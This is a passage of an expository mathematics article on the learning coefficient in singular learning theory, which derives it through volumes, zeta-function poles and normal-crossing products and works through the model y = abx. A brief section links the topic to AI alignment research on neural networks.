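# The learning coefficient of a monomial Kullback-Leibler divergence, worked through the model y = abx

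## What does a learning coefficient measure?

The learning coefficient of a Bayesian statistical model, usually written λ, is the rate at which the prior probability of nearly correct parameters shrinks as the standard for "nearly correct" gets stricter. It depends on both the model and the process that generates the data. For most textbook models, λ is half the number of parameters. When some parameters are redundant, as in neural networks, λ is usually smaller, and it replaces half the parameter count in the formulas that penalise a model for its complexity. Singular learning theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such models. Algebraic geometers call the same number the real log canonical threshold.

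### The model, the truth and the prior

A parametric model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting w of d real numbers, the parameters. Take a regression of y on x in which y has mean cx and Gaussian noise of variance 1. The only parameter is the slope c, and for a given x the model assigns to y the density

p(y | x, c) = (2π)^(−1/2) exp(−(y − cx)²/2).

The data come from a true distribution q. Suppose that the model contains q, so that some slope c₀ is exactly right.

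The Kullback-Leibler divergence K(w) is the log-likelihood that one loses, on an average observation from q, by using the parameter w instead of the true distribution. K is never negative, and it is zero exactly where the model matches q; those parameters make up the zero set. For the regression, write y = c₀x + e, where e is the noise. The loss on one observation is half of (y − cx)² − e², which multiplies out to (c₀ − c)²x²/2 + (c₀ − c)xe. The second term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero whatever x is. If the inputs have mean square 1, what remains is

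K(c) = (c − c₀)²/2.

Each entry of the Fisher information matrix is the product of the derivatives of log p with respect to a pair of parameters, averaged over the data. At a parameter that matches the truth, it equals the matrix of second derivatives of K, and so gives the quadratic part of K. In the regression, the matrix is the single number 1.

A Bayesian also needs a prior φ(w), a probability density on the parameters that is fixed before any data arrive. After n observations X₁, ..., Xₙ one can average their likelihood over the prior:

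Zₙ = ∫ p(X₁ | w) ⋯ p(Xₙ | w) φ(w) dw.

This is the marginal likelihood, the density that the model and its prior together assign to the sample. The free energy is Fₙ = −log Zₙ. The name comes from statistical physics, where an integral of the same form is called the partition function. Lower free energy means the model predicted the data better, and Bayesians use it to choose between models.

### The volume of nearly correct parameters

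How does K enter the marginal likelihood? Over n observations, a parameter w falls behind the truth by nK(w) units of log-likelihood on average. So parameters with K far above 1/n contribute almost nothing to Zₙ, while those with K below 1/n contribute about as much as the truth itself. What matters is how much prior probability lies where K is small. Call it the volume:

V(ε) = the prior probability that K(w) ≤ ε.

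Suppose that K is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, and that the prior is smooth and positive on a bounded region. Then, as Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the result, the volume for small ε behaves like

V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where C is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a whole number between 1 and d. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity.

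In the regression, let the true slope be 0 and let the prior be uniform between −1 and 1. Then K(c) ≤ ε means |c| ≤ √(2ε), so V(ε) = √(2ε). The volume is about 0.14 at ε = 0.01 and about 0.014 at ε = 0.0001. Making ε a hundred times smaller leaves a tenth of the prior probability, so λ = 1/2. V(ε) has no logarithmic factor, so m = 1. *Introduction to Singular Learning Theory*, a set of online notes, gives the general formula, in which λ is the limit of log_a(V(aε)/V(ε)) as ε → 0, for any fixed positive a other than 1.

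When m is larger than 1, the logarithm increases the volume, but much less than lowering λ would. At ε = 10^(-6), log(1/ε) is about 14, while lowering λ from 1 to 1/2 raises ε^λ from a millionth to a thousandth.

### Two equivalent definitions

One can replace the random likelihood in Zₙ by its average behaviour and integrate that instead. For large n,

∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw ≈ C′ n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1),

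with the same λ and m. Minus the logarithm of the right-hand side is λ log n − (m−1) log log n, plus a constant. The free energy of real, random data has the same two terms, but that takes a separate theorem.

The other definition uses the zeta function of K,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw.

In the regression this integral equals 2^(−z)/(2z + 1). The integral converges only when the real part of z is above −1/2, but the formula is defined everywhere except at z = −1/2, a pole, where it goes to infinity. For any analytic K, the zeta function extends in the same way to the whole complex plane, and all its poles are negative real numbers. The largest pole is −λ, and its order is m, which means that the function grows like 1/(z + λ)^m near it.

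It may look like a coincidence that a volume, a decay rate and a pole all give the same number. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, explains it through the density v(t) = dV/dt, which is the prior probability per unit of K at the level K = t. Both integrals over the parameters collapse to integrals over t alone:

∫ exp(−nt) v(t) dt and ∫ t^z v(t) dt.

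Suppose V(t) = t^λ for t between 0 and 1, so that v(t) = λt^(λ−1). The first integral then decays as a constant times n^(−λ), and the second equals λ/(z + λ), which has a pole at −λ. Each extra factor of log(1/t) in v introduces a factor of log n into the first integral and raises the order of the pole in the second by one. The volume is the easiest of the three to picture, but the zeta function is often easier to calculate with.

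Readers who compare sources should watch for two conventions. Lin integrates K^(−z), and so does Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*. That flips the sign, so λ becomes the smallest positive pole; both also write θ for the multiplicity. The other convention changes the number itself. Geometers often start from functions whose squares add up to K and report the exponent for those functions. Graziani notes that if K is a constant times f₁² + ... + f_r², the threshold of the f's is 2λ. For instance, Lin, Uhler and colleagues (2012), in *Hypersurfaces and their singularities in partial correlation testing*, give f = x on the square from −1 to 1 an exponent of 1, because the strip |x| ≤ ε has probability ε. With K = x² the strip is |x| ≤ √ε and the exponent is 1/2. (To make matters worse, λ in that paper is the width of the strip.)

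### Regular models

Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani (2026), in *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory*, call a model regular if a single parameter w₀ minimises K, w₀ lies in the interior of the parameter space, and the Fisher information matrix at w₀ is invertible. The slope regression meets all three conditions.

Since K has its minimum, zero, at w₀, its power series there starts with the quadratic part. An invertible Fisher matrix means that this part is positive in every direction. Close to w₀, then, K lies between two positive multiples of the squared distance, α|w − w₀|² and β|w − w₀|². The region K ≤ ε contains a ball of radius √(ε/β) and fits inside a ball of radius √(ε/α). A ball of radius r in d dimensions has volume proportional to r^d, so V(ε) is of order ε^(d/2). Hence

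λ = d/2 and m = 1.

The prior affects only the constant factor in the volume, if it is positive at w₀. Reducing the allowed divergence by a factor of a hundred divides the volume by ten billion in a model with ten parameters, compared with ten in the one-parameter regression.

The integral of exp(−nK) gives the same answer. If we keep only the quadratic part of K, the integral is Gaussian. It equals φ(w₀)(2π/n)^(d/2) divided by the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, so it decays as n^(−d/2).

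Statisticians built the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) on this value. BIC approximates the free energy by minus the log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameter, plus (d/2) log n, and selects the model with the lowest total. With 1,000 observations, each parameter adds half of log 1000, about 3.5, to the total, so an extra parameter lowers the total only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than that.

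### Singular models

A singular model fails at least one of the conditions for regularity, usually because different parameters give the same distribution. (*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) instead counts regular models as singular and calls the rest "strictly singular".) For example, the slope of the regression can be written as a product of two parameters, so that y has mean abx. The settings a = 2, b = 3 and a = 1, b = 6 both give a slope of 6, so data cannot distinguish them. This product model can represent the same lines as the one-parameter regression, but its best parameters form a curve, or a pair of crossing lines if the true slope is 0.

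K stays at zero along such a curve, so its second derivative in that direction is also zero and the Fisher matrix is not invertible. The quadratic part of K no longer confines w to a small ball, and the Gaussian formula would require dividing by zero. When the true slope is 0, K = a²b²/2, and every second derivative vanishes at the origin, where the two lines cross. The quadratic approximation there is the constant zero, so it can't be used to determine how fast K grows.

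Counting only the directions in which the quadratic part is positive can still give the wrong learning coefficient. Suzuki and colleagues study a model of test answers in which the chance of a correct response depends on a question's discrimination times the gap between a student's ability and the question's difficulty. They show that, near any correct parameter, the learning coefficient is half the sum of the rank of the Fisher matrix and S, the number of questions whose discrimination is zero and whose difficulty equals every student's ability. Half the rank alone is therefore too small whenever S is positive.

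The learning coefficient depends on how K rises away from its zeros, so the zero set alone does not determine it. For example, w² and w⁴ both vanish only at w = 0, but the volume of the region where the function is less than ε scales as ε^(1/2) for w² and ε^(1/4) for w⁴.

The region near the zero set tends to have extra volume where the set crosses itself, as simulations by Lin and colleagues illustrate. They drew random weights for causal graphs with 6 and with 10 variables and recorded how often a partial correlation between two connected variables fell below a small threshold. When it does, an algorithm that infers the graph from data can miss the connection. These small correlations were more common in graphs shaped like chains than in graphs shaped like stars, which they attribute to the deeper singularities of the chains.

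### Where the theory comes from, and why alignment researchers use it

Sumio Watanabe developed the theory in papers from around 2000. *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (1999) proved that λ and m govern the free energy of singular models and showed how to compute them by changing variables until K becomes a product of powers. *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines* (1999) gave the bound λ ≤ d/2. The standard reference is Watanabe's monograph, *Algebraic geometry and statistical learning theory* (2009).

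The learning coefficient comes up in AI alignment because neural networks are singular. Levine's paper inviting mathematicians to work on AI safety gives a simple example. If a layer gives zero weight to one of its inputs from the layer below, the weights that produce that input can take any values without changing the network's output. A large network also has a vast number of parameter settings that fit its training data perfectly but give different outputs on other inputs. Which of these settings training finds may determine how the network behaves in deployment. In Bayesian learning, among settings that fit the truth equally well, the neighbourhoods with the smallest λ gain a growing share of the posterior probability as data accumulate. Levine treats it as an open question whether gradient descent, the method used to train networks in practice, also tends towards settings with small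 λ.

*Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) raises a different worry about alignment. In a singular model the role of a parameter is not unique, so an engineer cannot tell by inspecting the parameters whether the machine has learned what its designer intended.

In practice researchers estimate the local learning coefficient, which is λ computed in a small neighbourhood of the parameters that training reached. *Patterning* (2026) uses it to measure a solution's complexity. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports that researchers have applied the estimate and related methods to Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, a network that scores other models' outputs. The same paper warns that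 earlier work at this scale had not separated the estimate from the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much a parameter matters.

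## Why is the answer the minimum of (h_j+1)/(2k_j)?

Finding λ directly from its definition means measuring the volume of the region where K is small, and for most functions that region's shape is too complicated to work with. The calculation is much simpler for a product of powers of the coordinates, whose learning coefficient follows from the exponents with one division per coordinate. This special case applies widely because, as Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, a change of variables turns an analytic function, near any of its zeros, into such a product times a factor that never vanishes.

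### The theorem

K and the prior are in normal crossing form near a point if there are coordinates w_1, ..., w_d, all zero at that point, in which

K(w) = a(w) w_1^(2k_1) ⋯ w_d^(2k_d),

φ(w) = b(w) |w_1|^(h_1) ⋯ |w_d|^(h_d).

Here a and b are smooth and positive, and the k_j and h_j are nonnegative integers. The powers in K are even because K is never negative. If h_j is above zero, the density is zero where w_j = 0. This can come from the prior itself, but more often it comes from the volume factor of a change of variables.

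For each coordinate with k_j > 0, compute the candidate

λ_j = (h_j + 1)/(2k_j).

By the theorem, λ for a small box around the point is the smallest of the values (h_j+1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates j that attain it.

Suzuki and colleagues explicitly restrict the minimum to coordinates with k_j > 0. A coordinate with k_j = 0 does not appear in the product, so making it small does not make K small. (The formula would divide by zero there, and reading the result as infinity gives the right idea, since an infinite term never lowers the minimum.) If every k_j is zero, K stays above some positive number near the point, so V(ε) is exactly zero once ε is small enough. Lin sets λ = ∞ in that case.

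### First proof: the poles of the zeta function

Start with the cleanest case. Let the parameters fill the unit cube, let a = 1, and let b be the constant that makes the total probability 1. Each coordinate then has density (h_j + 1)w_j^(h_j) between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Both K and the prior are products of functions of single coordinates, so the zeta integral splits into one-dimensional integrals:

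ζ(z) = ∏ ∫₀¹ (h_j + 1) w_j^(2k_j z + h_j) dw_j = ∏ (h_j + 1)/(2k_j z + h_j + 1).

A factor with k_j = 0 equals 1 and drops out. Dividing the top and bottom of any other factor by 2k_j turns it into λ_j/(z + λ_j), which has a single pole at z = −λ_j. The poles of the product are therefore at the values −λ_j, and the largest pole, the one nearest to zero, comes from the smallest λ_j. If m coordinates share that smallest value, m factors have a pole at the same point, so the product has a pole of order m there.

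Zwiernik (2010), in *An asymptotic approximation of the marginal likelihood for general Markov models*, does the same calculation on a box centred at the origin. If the box extends a distance r from the origin, the integral over w_j from 0 to r has the extra factor r^(2k_j z + h_j + 1), which is never zero or infinite, so the poles do not move. The negative half of each axis contributes as much as the positive half, so including it only doubles the integral.

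Geometers often phrase the calculation as a question about integrability. Jaudon (2026), in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs*, defines the threshold of a function f as the largest s up to which |f|^(−s) has a finite integral near the point. For K in normal crossing form, the integrand behaves like w_j^(h_j − 2k_j s) near w_j = 0, so its integral is finite only if the exponent is above −1, which means s < λ_j. This condition has to hold for every coordinate that appears in K, as Amir and Ghosh (2026) point out in *On higher-order geometric refinements of classical covariance asymptotics*. The integral therefore becomes infinite once s reaches the smallest λ_j.

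### Second proof: a sum of waiting times

The argument from the poles is quick but gives little intuition for why a minimum appears. It helps to look at how a product of numbers between 0 and 1 becomes small.

If w_j^(2k_j) ≤ ε for a single j, then K ≤ ε whatever the other coordinates are. The condition on w_j holds when w_j ≤ ε^(1/(2k_j)), which has probability ε^((h_j+1)/(2k_j)) = ε^(λ_j) under the density above. So V(ε) is at least ε^(λ_j) for every j. Since ε is below 1, the largest of these bounds has the smallest exponent, so λ cannot exceed the smallest λ_j.

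It remains to check that combinations, in which several factors are moderately small, do not add enough volume to lower the exponent further. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Define T_j = −log(w_j^(2k_j)) for each coordinate with k_j > 0. Then

P(T_j > t) = P(w_j < e^(−t/(2k_j))) = e^(−λ_j t).

This is the exponential distribution with rate λ_j, which describes the waiting time for an event that has the same chance of happening in every instant. The T_j are independent and add up to −log K, so K ≤ ε exactly when their sum is at least log(1/ε). If T_j is the time taken by stage j of a job whose stages run one after another, V(ε) is the probability that the whole job takes at least log(1/ε).

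When such a job takes extremely long, the slowest stage is usually to blame. Suppose one stage has a lower rate than all the others. Call its rate λ, and let R be the time that the other stages take together. For the total to exceed t, the slow stage must last longer than t − R, which has probability e^(−λ(t−R)) as long as R is below t. This equals e^(−λt) times e^(λR). The average of e^(λR) is finite because every stage in R has a rate above λ; it is the product of λ_j/(λ_j − λ) over those stages. The chance that R alone exceeds t falls off faster than e^(−λt), so one can ignore it. With t = log(1/ε),

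V(ε) ≈ ε^λ ∏ λ_j/(λ_j − λ), where the product runs over the candidates above λ.

The faster stages affect the constant but not the exponent. The constant grows without limit as some λ_j decreases towards λ, so a different formula is needed when the two are equal.

Suppose, then, that m stages share the lowest rate. Think of a single stream of events arriving at rate λ. The m stages together last until the m-th event, so they take longer than t exactly when fewer than m events have arrived by time t. The number of arrivals has a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability

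e^(−λt) (1 + λt + (λt)²/2 + ... + (λt)^(m−1)/(m−1)!).

For large t the last term dominates. It contributes t^(m−1), which is (log 1/ε)^(m−1), and the faster stages again change only the constant.

When m stages have the same rate λ, every division of a total time t among them has the same probability density, λ^m e^(−λt), and the space of possible divisions grows like t^(m−1). This growth produces the logarithm. In terms of the parameters, K can be made tiny through w_1 alone, w_2 alone, or any combination of the two, and when their candidates are equal, none of these ways is favored over another. If one candidate is strictly smaller, nearly all of the volume lies where that coordinate accounts for most of the reduction in K.

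The two proofs use the same algebra. The zeta function is the prior average of K^z, which is the average of e^(−zT) with T = −log K. Because T is a sum of independent exponential times with rates λ_j, this average is the product of the factors λ_j/(z + λ_j).

### Sums behave differently

The minimum depends on K being a product. Amir and Ghosh also treat the case where K is a sum of powers, c_1w_1^(2k_1) + ... + c_dw_d^(2k_d), with positive coefficients and every k_j at least 1. They prove that the candidates then add up:

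λ = λ_1 + ... + λ_d.

A sum of non-negative terms is small only if every term is small. Each w_j must be below a multiple of ε^(1/(2k_j)), and the probabilities of these independent events multiply, so the exponents of ε add. With a uniform prior, w_1² + w_2⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, while the product w_1²w_2⁴ has λ = 1/4.

In suitable coordinates, a regular model's K is a sum of d squares near the best parameter. Each square contributes 1/2, so the learning coefficient is d/2. Lin proves a more general rule for two sums of squares in separate sets of variables. The learning coefficient of their sum is the sum of their coefficients, and the learning coefficient of their product is the smaller of the two. If the two coefficients are equal, the multiplicity of the product is the sum of the two multiplicities.

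### Two cases with three coordinates

Take K = w_1²w_2⁴w_3⁶ on the unit cube, so that k = (1, 2, 3), and give it two different priors.

With h = (0, 0, 2) the density is 3w_3². The candidates are 1/2, 1/4 and 3/6 = 1/2, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. The first and third coordinates tie, but above the minimum, where a tie doesn't count. For a product as simple as this one can split the zeta function into partial fractions and get the volume exactly:

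V(ε) = 4ε^(1/4) − (3 + ½ log(1/ε)) ε^(1/2).

The tie between w_1 and w_3 does produce a logarithm, but it sits in the second term, which becomes negligible next to the first.

With h = (0, 1, 2) the density is 6w_2w_3². Now the candidates are 1/2, 2/4 and 3/6. All three equal 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 3, and the formula for three equal rates gives

V(ε) = ε^(1/2) (1 + ½ log(1/ε) + ⅛ (log(1/ε))²).

| ε | V(ε) for h = (0, 0, 2) | V(ε) for h = (0, 1, 2) |
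|---|---|---|
| 10^(−4) | 0.324 | 0.162 |
| 10^(−8) | 0.0388 | 0.00526 |
| 10^(−12) | 0.00398 | 0.000110 |

In each row, ε is ten thousand times smaller than in the row before. A pure power with λ = 1/4 would fall by a factor of 10 per row, and the values for the first prior fall by similar factors, 8.4 and 9.7. A pure power with λ = 1/2 would fall by a factor of 100, but the values for the second prior fall by factors of only 31 and 48, because the growing squared logarithm offsets part of the decrease. Estimating the exponent without accounting for the logarithm would give 0.37 from the first two rows and 0.42 from the last two. This estimate approaches 1/2 slowly.

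The only difference between the priors is the extra factor w_2, which makes small values of w_2 less likely. Under the first prior, K was small mostly because w_2 was small, so the extra factor raises λ from 1/4 to 1/2. Raising h_2 to 2 lifts the second candidate to 3/4, but λ stays at 1/2 because the candidates for w_1 and w_3 are still 1/2, and m falls to 2. Raising h_2 further changes neither λ nor m. With the first prior, λ would remain 1/4 however much h_1 and h_3 were raised.

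### Why positive factors drop out

In practice, K is rarely just a product and the prior is rarely just a power, so the theorem includes the factors a and b. Neither factor appears in the answer.

Let M be the product of powers in K, so that K = aM. On a small closed box, a lies between two positive constants c and C, so cM ≤ K ≤ CM. Therefore M ≤ ε/C implies K ≤ ε, and K ≤ ε implies M ≤ ε/c. The volume for K at the level ε thus lies between the volumes for M at the levels ε/C and ε/c. Dividing ε by a constant multiplies ε^λ by a constant and adds a constant to log(1/ε), and the added constant becomes negligible compared with the logarithm as ε shrinks. So λ and m are the same for K as for M. If the factor b also lies between two positive constants, it multiplies every volume by a factor between those constants, so it doesn't change λ or m either.

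Lin states the first half as a general rule, that two functions have the same λ and m if each is at most a constant multiple of the other. Suzuki and colleagues use this rule to replace the Kullback-Leibler divergence of their test-answer model with simpler expressions.

The factor has to be positive only for real parameters. Kosta and Windisch (2024), in *Classification of real hyperplane singularities by real log canonical thresholds*, give the example xy(y² + 1)². Since y² + 1 is never zero for real y, the function has the same real threshold (1) and multiplicity (2) as xy. These values are for the function itself, not its square. Over the complex numbers, y² + 1 vanishes at y = ±i, and the threshold drops to 1/2. This is why geometers include the word "real" in their name for λ. Saito (2007), in *On real log canonical thresholds*, notes that the largest pole of a function's real zeta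 function can differ from its threshold over the complex numbers.

Lin's Proposition 2.1 reaches a stronger conclusion by another route. It concerns a pure product of powers on the region where all coordinates are non-negative, with a density equal to w_1^(h_1) ⋯ w_d^(h_d) times a smooth function. That function must be positive at the origin and zero outside a bounded region, but it may also vanish at other places inside the region, where the squeeze between constants would fail. The proof expands the smooth function in a Taylor polynomial around the origin and integrates it term by term. A term with powers α_1, ..., α_d raises each h_j to h_j + α_j, which moves the candidates to

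(h_j + α_j + 1)/(2k_j).

None of these is smaller than the original λ_j, so no Taylor term can create a pole to the right of −λ. Lin's argument shows that the remainder of the expansion creates none either. The pole at −λ remains because a density is never negative, so contributions to the pole from different places cannot cancel. The expansion also gives the other poles and extends the zeta function to the whole complex plane.

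Two conditions in the theorem are easy to overlook. The first is that the density must not exclude the set where the tied coordinates are all zero. In the case h = (0, 1, 2) above, if the density excludes all parameters with w_3 below 0.1, then w_3⁶ is only a positive factor. The exponent stays at 1/2, because w_1 and w_2 still give that value, but the multiplicity falls from 3 to 2.

The other condition is that the region must be a box in the coordinates used, because a constraint that ties parameters together, such as an ordering, can change λ. Lin considers xy² near a corner where x and y are both non-negative. The candidates are 1 for x and 1/2 for y, so the rule gives 1/2, which is also the answer on the wedge where y ≤ x. On the wedge where x ≤ y, the answer is 2/3, because that wedge touches the line y = 0 only at the corner, so y cannot approach 0 while x stays fixed at a positive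 value.

### From the largest pole to the volume

To get from the poles to the volume, one can go through v(t), the prior probability per unit of K at the level K = t. Suppose that near its largest pole the zeta function behaves like D/(z + λ)^m for some positive number D. The function

D t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1)/(m−1)!

has exactly this zeta function when one integrates it against t^z from 0 to 1, so it is the part of v(t) that belongs to this pole. Every other pole, at −α say, contributes a term with t^(α−1) and perhaps some logarithms. Since α is larger than λ, that term becomes negligible as t goes to zero. (The standard tool for recovering v from ζ in this way is the inverse Mellin transform.)

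The leading term then gives both the volume and the integral of exp(−nK), constants included:

V(ε) ≈ D/(λ (m−1)!) · ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw ≈ D Γ(λ)/(m−1)! · n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. Lin works out the corresponding coefficients for every pole, including the lower powers of the logarithm.

We can check these formulas on the three-coordinate example. For h = (0, 0, 2), the zeta function is 1/(16(z + 1/4)(z + 1/2)²). Near z = −1/4 the remaining factors multiply to 1, so D = 1 and V(ε) ≈ 4ε^(1/4), which agrees with the exact formula. The integral of exp(−nK) is then about Γ(1/4)n^(−1/4), or 3.63n^(−1/4). For h = (0, 1, 2), the zeta function is 1/(8(z + 1/2)³), so D = 1/8, and the first formula gives the same leading term as before, ⅛ε^(1/2)(log 1/ε)².

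### When every h_j is zero

If K is already a product of powers in the model's own parameters, and the prior is positive where they vanish, every h_j is zero. The candidates are then 1/(2k_j), and the smallest belongs to the largest exponent:

λ = 1/(2 max k_j),

with m equal to the number of coordinates that have this largest exponent. Jaudon gives the same rule for a product of powers with exponents N_j, where the threshold is the smallest 1/N_j. For w_1²w_2⁴w_3⁶ with a uniform prior the candidates are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/6, so λ = 1/6.

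In this special case λ is at most 1/2, however many parameters there are. For example, if K is the product of a hundred squared coordinates, with a uniform prior on the unit cube, then λ = 1/2, whereas a regular model with a hundred parameters has λ = 50. But all hundred coordinates tie for the minimum, so the multiplicity is 100, and ε^(1/2) alone is a very poor guide to the volume at any ordinary ε. The hundred waiting times each have mean 2, so their total is typically around 200, and about half of the prior probability lies where K is below e^(−200), or roughly 10^(−87).

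### Who found the rule

The rule predates its use in statistics. Vladimir Arnold, Sabir Gusein-Zade and Alexander Varchenko analysed such integrals in their book on singularities, with oscillatory integrals as a main application. An oscillatory integral has exp(iτf) in place of exp(−nK), and mathematicians study how fast it decays as τ grows. Lin takes the proof of Proposition 2.1 from a lemma in that book. Zwiernik says that Arnold, Gusein-Zade and Varchenko, and independently Watanabe, developed the theory linking the poles to the decay of exp(−nK).

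Much of the older work goes back to an article by Varchenko, according to the survey *Archimedean Zeta Functions and Oscillatory Integrals* (2021). Varchenko showed how to read the decay rate from the Newton polyhedron of f, a convex shape built from the exponents in f's power series, when f meets a non-degeneracy condition. According to the survey, Joe Kamimoto and Toshihiro Nose extended this to amplitudes (the functions that multiply the oscillating factor, as the prior multiplies exp(−nK)) that vanish at a critical point of f. Their paper, *Asymptotic analysis of oscillatory integrals via the Newton polyhedra* (2012), begins its study of the poles with an amplitude that is a product of powers, whose exponents correspond to the h_j.

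## How is the calculation done for y = abx?

In the product model, y has mean abx and Gaussian noise of variance 1. Suppose x has no effect on y, so the true slope is 0. K is then already a product of powers, so the rule gives λ without a change of variables. The model is also simple enough to compute the zeta function, the volume and the integral of exp(−nK) directly, which lets us check the rule against each definition of λ.

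### From the model to the number

The product model is the one-parameter regression with its slope c written as ab. When the inputs have mean square 1, that regression has K = (c − c₀)²/2, where c₀ is the true slope. Putting c = ab and c₀ = 0 gives

K(a, b) = a²b²/2.

K depends on the distribution of x only through the mean square of x. Doubling the mean square would double K, but a constant factor changes neither λ nor m.

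K is zero when a = 0 or b = 0, so the zero set consists of the two coordinate axes. To match K with the normal crossing form, take the constant 1/2 as the positive factor. Both a and b appear squared, which means k = (1, 1). For the prior, take the uniform density on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1. This density equals 1/4 everywhere on the square, including on the axes, so h = (0, 0). The candidates are

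(0 + 1)/(2·1) = 1/2 for a, and (0 + 1)/(2·1) = 1/2 for b.

Hence λ = 1/2 and, because of the tie, m = 2.

The rule applies to a small box around one point, but the square contains infinitely many zeros of K. Suzuki and colleagues define the global λ as the smallest local λ on the zero set, and the global m as the largest multiplicity among the points with that λ. Near the point a = 0.5, b = 0, a² stays between two positive constants, so K behaves like b², with λ = 1/2 and m = 1. Every other point on the axes except the origin has the same λ and m. The origin also has λ = 1/2 but has m = 2, so the global values are λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

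The product a²b² also appears in the test-answer model that Suzuki and colleagues study. For one student, whose ability the model fixes at zero, and one question with discrimination a and difficulty b, the log-odds of a correct answer are −ab. If the true chance of a correct answer is 1/2, K lies between two positive multiples of a²b² near the origin, so again λ = 1/2 and m = 2. With M such questions, K is comparable to a sum of M such products in separate variables. Their learning coefficients add up to M/2, and the multiplicity is M + 1.

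### The zeta function

The four quadrants of the square contribute equally to the zeta integral, which cancels the prior density of 1/4. What is left is an integral over the positive unit square, and it splits into two identical factors:

ζ(z) = 2^(−z) ∫₀¹ a^(2z) da ∫₀¹ b^(2z) db = 2^(−z)/(2z + 1)².

The only pole is at z = −1/2 and has order 2, which confirms λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For the regression with a single slope, the zeta function was 2^(−z)/(2z + 1), so the second parameter adds another factor of 1/(2z + 1), with its pole in the same place.

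Near the pole, 2^(−z) is close to √2 and (2z + 1)² equals 4(z + ½)², so the leading coefficient D is √2/4. Putting this into the general formulas for the leading terms gives

V(ε) ≈ (1/√2) ε^(1/2) log(1/ε),

∫ exp(−nK) φ da db ≈ √(π/8) n^(−1/2) log n.

Direct calculation should reproduce both of these and also supply the smaller terms.

### The volume

The condition K ≤ ε means that |ab| ≤ t, where t = √(2ε). This region is a cross whose arms lie along the axes and get thinner towards the edges of the square. By symmetry, its prior probability equals the area of the part of the positive unit square where ab ≤ t.

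Fix b and ask which values of a qualify. If b is at most t, all of them do. If b is larger, a has to be below t/b. Therefore

V(ε) = t + ∫ₜ¹ (t/b) db = t(1 − log t), with t = √(2ε),

as long as ε is at most 1/2. Since −log t is ½ log(1/ε) minus a constant, the leading term is the one that the zeta function gave.

The logarithm that comes with the tie arises from the integral of t/b. This integral contributes t log 10 for b between t and 10t, the same amount for b between 10t and 100t, and so on up to 1. A smaller ε makes t smaller, so more of these ranges fit between t and 1.

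### The integral of exp(−nK)

With real data, the log-likelihood fluctuates around its average, and this integral leaves the fluctuations out. By the same symmetry as before, it reduces to

I(n) = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ exp(−na²b²/2) da db.

Integrate over a first, with b held fixed. The substitution s = √n·b·a turns the inner integral into G(√n·b)/(√n·b), where

G(v) = ∫₀^v exp(−s²/2) ds

is the area under a bell curve from 0 to v. It starts at 0 and levels off at √(π/2). Substituting v = √n·b in the remaining integral gives

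I(n) = n^(−1/2) ∫₀^(√n) G(v)/v dv.

For small v, G(v) is close to v, so the integrand is close to 1 and the integral converges at zero. For large v, the integrand is close to √(π/2)/v, so its integral grows logarithmically. This already gives the form n^(−1/2) log n.

To find the constant that goes with the logarithm, integrate by parts:

∫₀^(√n) G(v)/v dv = ½ log n · G(√n) − ∫₀^(√n) log v · exp(−v²/2) dv.

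(The boundary term at v = 0 vanishes because v log v tends to zero.) When n is large, one can replace G(√n) by √(π/2) and extend the last integral to infinity. Its value is then −½√(π/2)(γ + log 2), where γ ≈ 0.5772 is Euler's constant. To see this, start from

∫₀^∞ v^s exp(−v²/2) dv = 2^((s−1)/2) Γ((s + 1)/2)

and differentiate both sides with respect to s at s = 0. On the left this produces the factor log v, and on the right it produces the derivative of the gamma function at 1/2, which is −√π(γ + 2 log 2). Collecting the terms,

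I(n) ≈ √(π/8) n^(−1/2) (log n + γ + log 2).

The two replacements together change the answer by n^(−1/2) times the integral of log(v/√n) exp(−v²/2) from √n to infinity, which is less than exp(−n/2). At n = 100, the formula is correct to more than twenty decimal places.

Lin's formula for the coefficients provides an independent check on the constant γ + log 2. Expanding the zeta function around its pole gives

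ζ(z) = D/(z + ½)² + D₁/(z + ½) + a finite remainder, with D = √2/4 and D₁ = −(√2/4) log 2.

In this sign convention, Lin's formula gives Γ(½)D as the coefficient of n^(−1/2) log n and Γ(½)D₁ − Γ′(½)D as the coefficient of n^(−1/2). These equal √(π/8) and √(π/8)(γ + log 2), as expected. The zeta function has no other poles, so the expansion has no other powers of n, which is consistent with the tiny error.

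### The same example in another convention

The method of doing one integral at a time comes from *Marginal likelihood and model selection for Gaussian latent tree and forest models* (Drton, Lin and colleagues, 2014). The paper's example is K = θ₁²θ₂² with a uniform prior on the unit square. In its models, unobserved variables connect the observed ones in a tree. Products arise because the correlation between two observed variables is the product of the correlations along the path that joins them.

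For the integral, Drton and colleagues find the leading term (√π/4) n^(−1/2) log n. Their K lacks the factor 1/2, which has the same effect as replacing n by 2n in the calculation above. Making that replacement in √(π/8) n^(−1/2) log n does give their coefficient, √π/4. (Anyone following their derivation line by line should know that it contains a slip. If Φ is the standard normal distribution function, as they define it, its argument in the inner integral should be √(2n)·θ₂ rather than √n·θ₂. The leading term survives.)

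They report the result as (1, 2) rather than (1/2, 2) because their convention doubles λ. Their zeta function has the exponent −z/2, so it becomes 1/(1 − z)², which has a double pole at z = 1. Under this convention, a regular model with d parameters has λ = d.

### Next to a regular model with two parameters

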